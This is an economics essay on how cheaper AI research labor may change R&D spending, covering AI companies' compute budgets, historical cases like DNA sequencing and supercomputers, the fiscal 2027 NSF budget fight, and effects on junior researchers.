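MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on its entire staff, and at Z.ai the ratio was 2.5. The ratio of R&D compute spending to research staff spending must be even higher, since some employees work in sales or administration.

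These budgets are growing faster than any science agency's could. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That is more than it spent in the first two quarters of 2026 combined, based on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That is slightly more than the NIH's budget, though much of OpenAI's compute serves customers.

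Research takes a large part of this compute. Gan cites estimates that R&D took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Gan also calculates from Anthropic's filings that serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, free users and the company's own everyday use, in unknown proportions.

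Most of the research compute runs experiments, which do not count as AI research labor. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* concludes that even training finished models takes only a small part, and that trial runs and other development work take the rest. It is still unknown how much of the compute runs models as researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) want companies to track how they divide their compute and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, and to give governments confidential reports of any figures too sensitive to publish.

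OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the best, though partial, evidence on that missing figure. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 a year, about the cost of a well-paid researcher. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. The organization's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than customer prices, and an agent running for eight hours does not necessarily do as much work as a researcher does in a day.

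This use has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's page listing Luke Emberson's work. The price of a given level of AI performance fell over the same period, so the researchers' demand looks very elastic. But the models also improved, and the researchers don't pay for their own tokens. OpenAI classifies only a tiny part of the agents' output as high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

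Total compute spending has also grown for reasons other than falling prices, so its growth doesn't measure how companies respond to them. The 37-fold improvement in the cost-effectiveness of Nvidia's chips, mentioned earlier, means that the price of computing fell by about a third each year. If that alone had made Anthropic's spending grow fourfold a year, the elasticity would be about 4.5, far above the estimates in any of the tax studies. But Anthropic also had much more money to spend. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

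Investors have supplied even more money than customers. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the documents for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic is offering 801 million new shares at an expected $70–78 each, which would raise $56–62 billion before fees (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025, or about $2.60 of costs for every dollar of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

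These companies' research budgets depend on what investors expect the research to be worth. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the AI better. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan is a bet on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has little reason to keep the savings from cheaper research instead of spending them on more research.

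The loop has limits. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to a donation program. Its commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure, now total about $895 billion. If revenue disappointed investors, the company would still have to pay for these commitments, and research would compete with paying customers for the same chips.

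That competition already matters. Gan points out that Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can move between research and customers, and that demand has usually exceeded supply. When chips are scarce, each hour an agent spends on research costs the company what a customer would have paid for that hour. An AI company's c may therefore be closer to the list price than to the cost of running the machines.

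### Whether research is the best use of AI

Epoch AI thinks companies will use AI mostly outside research, because formal R&D contributes less to the economy than people assume and companies capture little of that contribution. It cites US labor productivity, the value a worker produces per hour, which grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 percentage points of that annual growth to private R&D. Public R&D probably added about the same amount, which would bring the total to about a fifth of the growth. More and better equipment accounted for around half, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

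The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and it spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on R&D labor. A company selling AI workers would therefore have a far larger market outside R&D than within it. Epoch AI accepts that an AI that could do all R&D but nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But it argues that an AI capable of all R&D could also do most other jobs, and that those jobs would be worth more in total.

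Other research also finds that companies capture only part of the value of their innovations. Nordhaus (2004) estimated that US innovators kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) found a smaller gap, estimating that R&D earns a 55% return for society as a whole and a 21% return for the company that does it.

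But companies' low share of the value explains why they do too little research, not how they respond when it gets cheaper. Suppose a company keeps a tenth of the value of each project. It will skip a project worth $5 million to society if the research costs $1 million, but do it if the cost falls to $300,000. The elasticity depends on how many such projects there are, and the growth statistics don't show that.

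Productivity statistics also leave out some of the benefits of research. A treatment that adds healthy years to retired people's lives barely raises measured productivity, but patients and insurers will pay a lot for it. Researchers' high wages give companies another reason to use AI for research first. An AI worker that costs $50,000 a year would save money if it replaced a software engineer, but not if it replaced a shop assistant. If the best AI stays expensive for a while after it appears, research could be one of its first large uses.

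OpenAI fits this pattern, since its researchers' use of coding agents has grown faster than its other teams' use. But AI companies are unusual because their researchers work mostly on computers, know the tools well and get them before anyone else. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than developing and running the leading companies' models, so research could be a small share of the total even if those companies emphasize it heavily.

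Even if Epoch AI is right that most AI will do other work, companies could still greatly expand their research labor. Suppose research made up the same share of customers' AI spending as it does of what they pay people, about one-twentieth. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic alone would sell $3.4 billion of AI research labor a year. That would buy 34,000 researcher-equivalents at c = $100,000, or 340,000 at c = $10,000, which is about a quarter of the number of researchers US companies employ (1.3 million).

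## Would governments and universities spend more, or keep budgets as they are?

A science agency doesn't sell its results, so it can't earn more by doing more research, as a drug company might. Its money comes from a legislature, which sets a budget rather than an amount of research, usually by adjusting last year's figure. If research gets cheaper and the budget stays the same, the agency buys more research, which amounts to a price elasticity of one. Spending rises only if legislators treat the lower price as a reason to vote for a larger budget.

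If a budget is fixed, money for compute has to come from something else. If the NSF spent 4% of its $8.75 billion on AI research labor, that $350 million could otherwise pay about 3,500 people at $100,000 each, nearly a tenth of the roughly 40,000 full-time equivalents its grants support. The agency could also cut equipment or facilities instead of staff.

### Public research spending as a share of GDP

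NCSES reports that US federal funding for R&D peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964, during the race to the Moon, and fell to 0.63% in 2024. It has not risen above 0.70% since 2014. Business funding rose from under 1% of GDP in the 1960s to 2.54%. As a result, the federal share of all US R&D fell from 67% in 1964 to 18% in 2022, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D*.

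The NSF's history shows how hard it is to get more money even when politicians say they want to spend it. Widder (2026) calculates in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the agency's 2026 budget buys almost exactly what its 2006 budget did. Congress voted four times in twenty years to authorize doubling the budget, but an authorization only sets a target, and the separate bills that provide the money never matched it. For example, the 2002 law set a target of $9.8 billion after five years, but the NSF got $5.9 billion.

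European budgets have grown more, though mostly in line with the economy. EU governments' R&D budgets rose 60.5% between 2015 and 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus nearly doubles R&D funding over the past decade* (2026). As a share of GDP, they rose only from about 0.66% to 0.69%. Eurostat's *Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD)* (2023) put the share at 0.77% in 2021, so it has probably fallen since, although later revisions to GDP may explain part of the difference.

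Trends in government research funding vary a lot by country. Statistics Finland's *Government R&D funding in the state budget 2026* shows a rise of about 9% this year, to 1.08% of GDP, and Finnish law sets a target of 1.2% by 2030. Austria's funding is flat at about €4.8 billion, according to Statistics Austria (2026). Finland's target is a share of GDP, so it would stay the same if research cost half as much.

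US universities have been more willing to spend their own money on research, increasing it from about $12 billion in 2010 to $30.2 billion in 2024, or by roughly 80% after inflation. Nothing suggests that they spent more because research became cheaper. Universities compete for faculty and outside grants, and both require laboratories and equipment. They may not be able to continue this, since Congress has raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities to as much as 8%.

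### DNA sequencing

Two earlier price drops give some idea of what public funders do when a research tool gets much cheaper. The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the NIH, found that the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centers it funded fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, or roughly 180,000-fold.

Total spending on sequencing still rose. Revenue at Illumina, which makes most of the world's sequencing machines, grew from $367 million in 2007 to $4.6 billion in 2022, while the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 17,000-fold. If the fall in price explained all the growth, the elasticity would be about 1.26. This estimate is rough because Illumina earned most of its money from a different product in 2007, and many customers would have bought more sequencing anyway as new medical uses appeared.

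Much of the new money for sequencing came from outside research budgets, as patients and insurers began to pay for prenatal and cancer tests. Governments also added some. Britain announced £100 million in 2012 to sequence 100,000 genomes, and the US Congress promised in a 2016 law to spend about $1.5 billion over ten years on a national health study that includes sequencing.

But FASEB, an association of biology societies, estimated that the NIH as a whole lost about a fifth of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015. NIH-funded laboratories that bought more sequencing in those years mostly had to give up something else, often older ways of finding genes. The genome institute even cut spending on its main sequencing program, from about $416 million over the four years starting in 2011 to about $280 million over the four years starting in 2016. Sequencing prices had fallen so far that the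 program could still sequence many more genomes.

Cheaper sequencing also shifted costs to interpretation. In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis titled an article "The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?" because interpreting a genome still took many experts. Human review of AI-written papers poses a similar problem.

### Scientific computing

In 1977 the National Center for Atmospheric Research paid about $8.9 million for a Cray-1 supercomputer, which could do up to 160 million calculations a second. Frontier, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory switched on in 2022, cost about $600 million and does more than a billion billion calculations a second. After adjusting for inflation, the price of a given speed fell roughly 500 million-fold, but Frontier still cost about 14 times as much as the Cray-1.

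A single record-breaking machine is a poor measure of total spending, and the NSF's budget suggests a weaker response to falling computing prices. In 1997 the agency committed about $340 million over five years to national computing centers, or about 2% of its budget. By the early 2020s its office for computing infrastructure had around $230 million a year, or 2.6% of the NSF's budget. That office also pays for networks and software, so the share for computing itself may not have risen, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew roughly 100,000-fold.

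The Department of Energy responded more strongly. Its Office of Science raised the budget for advanced computing from about $230 million in 2005 to about $1.1 billion in 2023, or from 6% of its spending to 13%. Most of this seems to have been new money, because the rest of the office's budget also grew, by about a third after inflation. The NSF's budget did not grow like this after 2006, so any extra computing it bought took money from other research.

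If the NSF treated AI labor as it treated supercomputers, the share of its budget spent on compute would settle at a few percent, and nearly all the growth in researcher-equivalents would come from falling prices. But supercomputers mostly did calculations that nobody had been doing by hand. AI labor does work that agencies already pay people to do, so an agency could find the money for it more easily, by paying fewer people.

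### Does extra money buy research or raise pay?

Even when a legislature votes for more money, it may not buy much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on wages and found that a significant fraction of increased federal R&D spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, whose number changes slowly.

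Pay rose most in defense-related fields. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on the study, names aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers among those whose pay rose, while mining and civil engineers got no such raises. Private companies had to match the higher pay, so federal spending crowded out some of their research.

The share of extra spending on researchers that goes into higher pay depends on the elasticity of supply, η (eta), which is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises 1%. Spending is the number of researchers multiplied by their pay, so for small increases, a fraction 1/(1 + η) of the extra money raises pay and the rest hires more researchers. If η is 0.5, a 9% increase in spending raises pay by 6% and the number of researchers by 3%. If η is 10, the same increase raises pay by less than 1% and the number of researchers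 by more than 8%.

The best-known test since then came when Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the budget rose 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and 66% after adjusting for the prices biomedical researchers pay. So research costs rose only about 6% more than consumer prices, which is less than Goolsbee's argument might suggest, probably because laboratories could recruit abroad. Much of the growth in postdocs came from foreign-born PhDs, about half of them trained outside the United States.

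The doubling was still a poor way to buy research. Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that it raised scientific output, and biomedical publications kept growing at about the same rate as before. Then Congress stopped increasing the budget, and by 2007 inflation in research costs had cut its real value by 10.9%. The success rate for first-time applicants fell from 21% in 1998 to 15% in 2006. Laboratories had trained many more young scientists than the later budgets could support.

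More recent work finds larger long-run benefits. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied all significant postwar changes in the R&D appropriations of five large federal agencies. Increases in nondefense appropriations led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity, with an implied return of 140–210%. This is compatible with Goolsbee's result, since higher pay can draw more people into science over a decade or two.

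AI labor could avoid the delay of training new PhDs, because a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the chips. A single agency buys too little compute to change the price, so its η is close to infinite.

If demand from everyone rose at once, the extra money would mostly go to chip owners, because the number of chips, like the number of scientists, is nearly fixed over a few months. Chip output is growing fast, so such a shortage should ease within a year or two unless demand keeps growing faster than output.

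The problem Goolsbee described could also recur with the workers AI doesn't replace. If cheap AI research labor makes laboratories want to run many more experiments, they'll compete for the same technicians, trial nurses and experts able to check the results. A large budget increase could then raise those workers' pay before it produced many more experiments.

### Two forecasts

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheap power had many new uses. If research works the same way, funders will want far more results once each one costs less. They may then also need more researchers to choose questions, run experiments and decide which results to trust.

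When research gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the price elasticity of demand is above one. Keeping the same number of researchers employed is a harder condition to meet. If AI takes over half of the human work in each project, the amount of research has to double just to keep employment level, and the researchers would be doing different work.

*Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* calls for more public money to go to instruments. That is also a reason for total public spending to rise, because private companies are unlikely to build large shared instruments themselves. The essay's main example is China, where spending on scientific capital assets more than tripled between 2015 and 2024. Most of that came before AI could generate useful hypotheses, so it doesn't show how governments respond to AI, only what a government can do when it wants to.

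The opposite forecast is that funders will replace junior posts with compute and keep the savings. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask why an institution would pay a researcher when it could buy computing time instead. A postdoc at $100,000 a year is an obvious target for replacement if the same money buys ten researcher-equivalents of AI labor. A finance ministry could also conclude that the country can get the same research for less money.

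A legislature would have to set a smaller research budget to keep all of the savings, or a larger one to spend more. In the sequencing and computing cases, agencies mostly kept their budgets and did more with them, which suggests that neither change is usual. Total spending grew because hospitals, companies and a few special programs added their own money. No legislature yet seems to have raised or lowered its research budget because AI made research cheaper.

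### The fiscal 2027 budget

At first sight, the US administration's 2026 proposals seem to fit the second forecast. In April the White House asked Congress for about $3.96 billion for the NSF, 55% less than the year before, and planned to concentrate the agency's money on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI and quantum information science as its two "Frontier Initiatives". The success rate of grant applications would fall from 19% to 7%, according to Widder.

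Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the Department of Energy's new AI awards but worried about the NSF cut, which would be about 16 times the size of the awards (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

The administration wants to spend more on AI and less on the NSF, but savings from AI are probably not the reason for the cut. The administration had already proposed a 57% cut to the NSF for fiscal 2026, months before it announced Genesis, and Congress rejected that proposal in January 2026.

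Congress has again refused most of the cut. The House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion for the NSF, and the Senate committee's draft, published on November 12, would provide about $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the House committee backed a 17% cut to NASA's science programs, while the Senate draft has a modest increase.

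The table compares these amounts with the $8.75 billion for 2026. The last two columns show how much research each budget would buy, as a multiple of the 2026 level. They use the earlier cost function, with σ at 0.7 and thinking at 15–30% of the original cost. They ignore inflation and assume that AI can do all of the thinking.

| Proposal for the NSF | Amount | Change | Research if thinking is 10 times cheaper | Research if thinking is 100 times cheaper |
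|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | $3.96 billion | −55% | 0.6–0.8 | 0.7–1.1 |
| House committee | $7 billion | −20% | 1.0–1.4 | 1.2–1.9 |
| Senate draft | $8.83 billion | +1% | 1.3–1.7 | 1.5–2.4 |

Cheaper thinking could make up for the House committee's cut fairly soon. It could not make up for the administration's unless the price fell about a hundredfold and thinking was near the top of its estimated share, because a budget that small pays for less than half as many experiments at current prices. (Mathematics would be an exception, since thinking is nearly all it buys.)

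Congress has not settled any of these figures. The House committee finished its twelve spending bills in June, but ACTS's *News from the Hill* (2026) reports that all but one advanced on party-line votes, which leaves their chances on the House floor uncertain. Marcia Smith's *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (2026) reports that House appropriators introduced another stopgap bill on December 8, three days before the current stopgap law expires. The new one would run until March 19, 2027.

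NSF's budget will most likely stay close to last year's. The Senate drafts also keep most other civilian research agencies near their 2026 levels. But an appropriation doesn't guarantee that an agency will spend the money as Congress intended, as reports of about $1 billion in withheld NSF funds show. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists AI among the fields that the $8.8 billion should support but doesn't give it a separate amount.

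### Postdocs and students

If budgets stay flat, the effect of AI on junior posts depends on what laboratories cut to pay for compute. Students, postdocs and other temporary staff account for about 31% of a typical NIH award, on the assumptions used earlier. If laboratories moved 10% of their awards into compute and took all of it from those posts, they would employ about a third fewer junior people, compared with a tenth fewer if they cut everything in proportion.

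As AI gets cheaper, this pressure could ease, because laboratories would move money from thinking back to experiments. In biology and chemistry, that would probably include hiring people to run them. A flat budget can then support nearly as many junior posts as before, although more of them might be for technicians and fewer for people training to be independent scientists.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 41 million papers and found that teams using AI methods had about a third fewer junior scientists than other teams, but only about a tenth fewer established ones. Most of those papers predate AI agents, and computational projects may need fewer people anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone.

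Evidence from outside universities is consistent with this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations showed no such decline.

US universities have also been admitting fewer research students, but mainly because of money. The NSF awarded about 1,500 graduate fellowships in 2025, down from just over 2,000 in 2024. In October 2025 the Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard's main faculty would cut new PhD places in the sciences by more than 75% for two years. A researcher in one computer science department told Liu that it had limited recruitment to three graduate research scholars from 2024 for lack of funding. These cuts make it hard to detect any separate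 effect of AI. They also make it easier for AI to replace students, because a professor who can't recruit a student may try an AI subscription instead and then see less need for the student when funding returns.

Teaching duties protect some posts from replacement by AI. Many PhD students in mathematics earn their stipends by teaching undergraduates, so a department can't replace them with agents that only prove theorems. This matters because mathematics is the field where AI could otherwise replace the most work by junior researchers.

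Cutting junior posts would also reduce what public research money produces in the long run. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) describes a Congressional Budget Office paper that estimates the value of federal R&D in two ways, one of which tracks how the spending increases the number of researchers and their education. Cheaper proofs from AI wouldn't replace that benefit. If agencies fund fewer students now, in ten years they could have plenty of AI labor but too few experts who can check its work.
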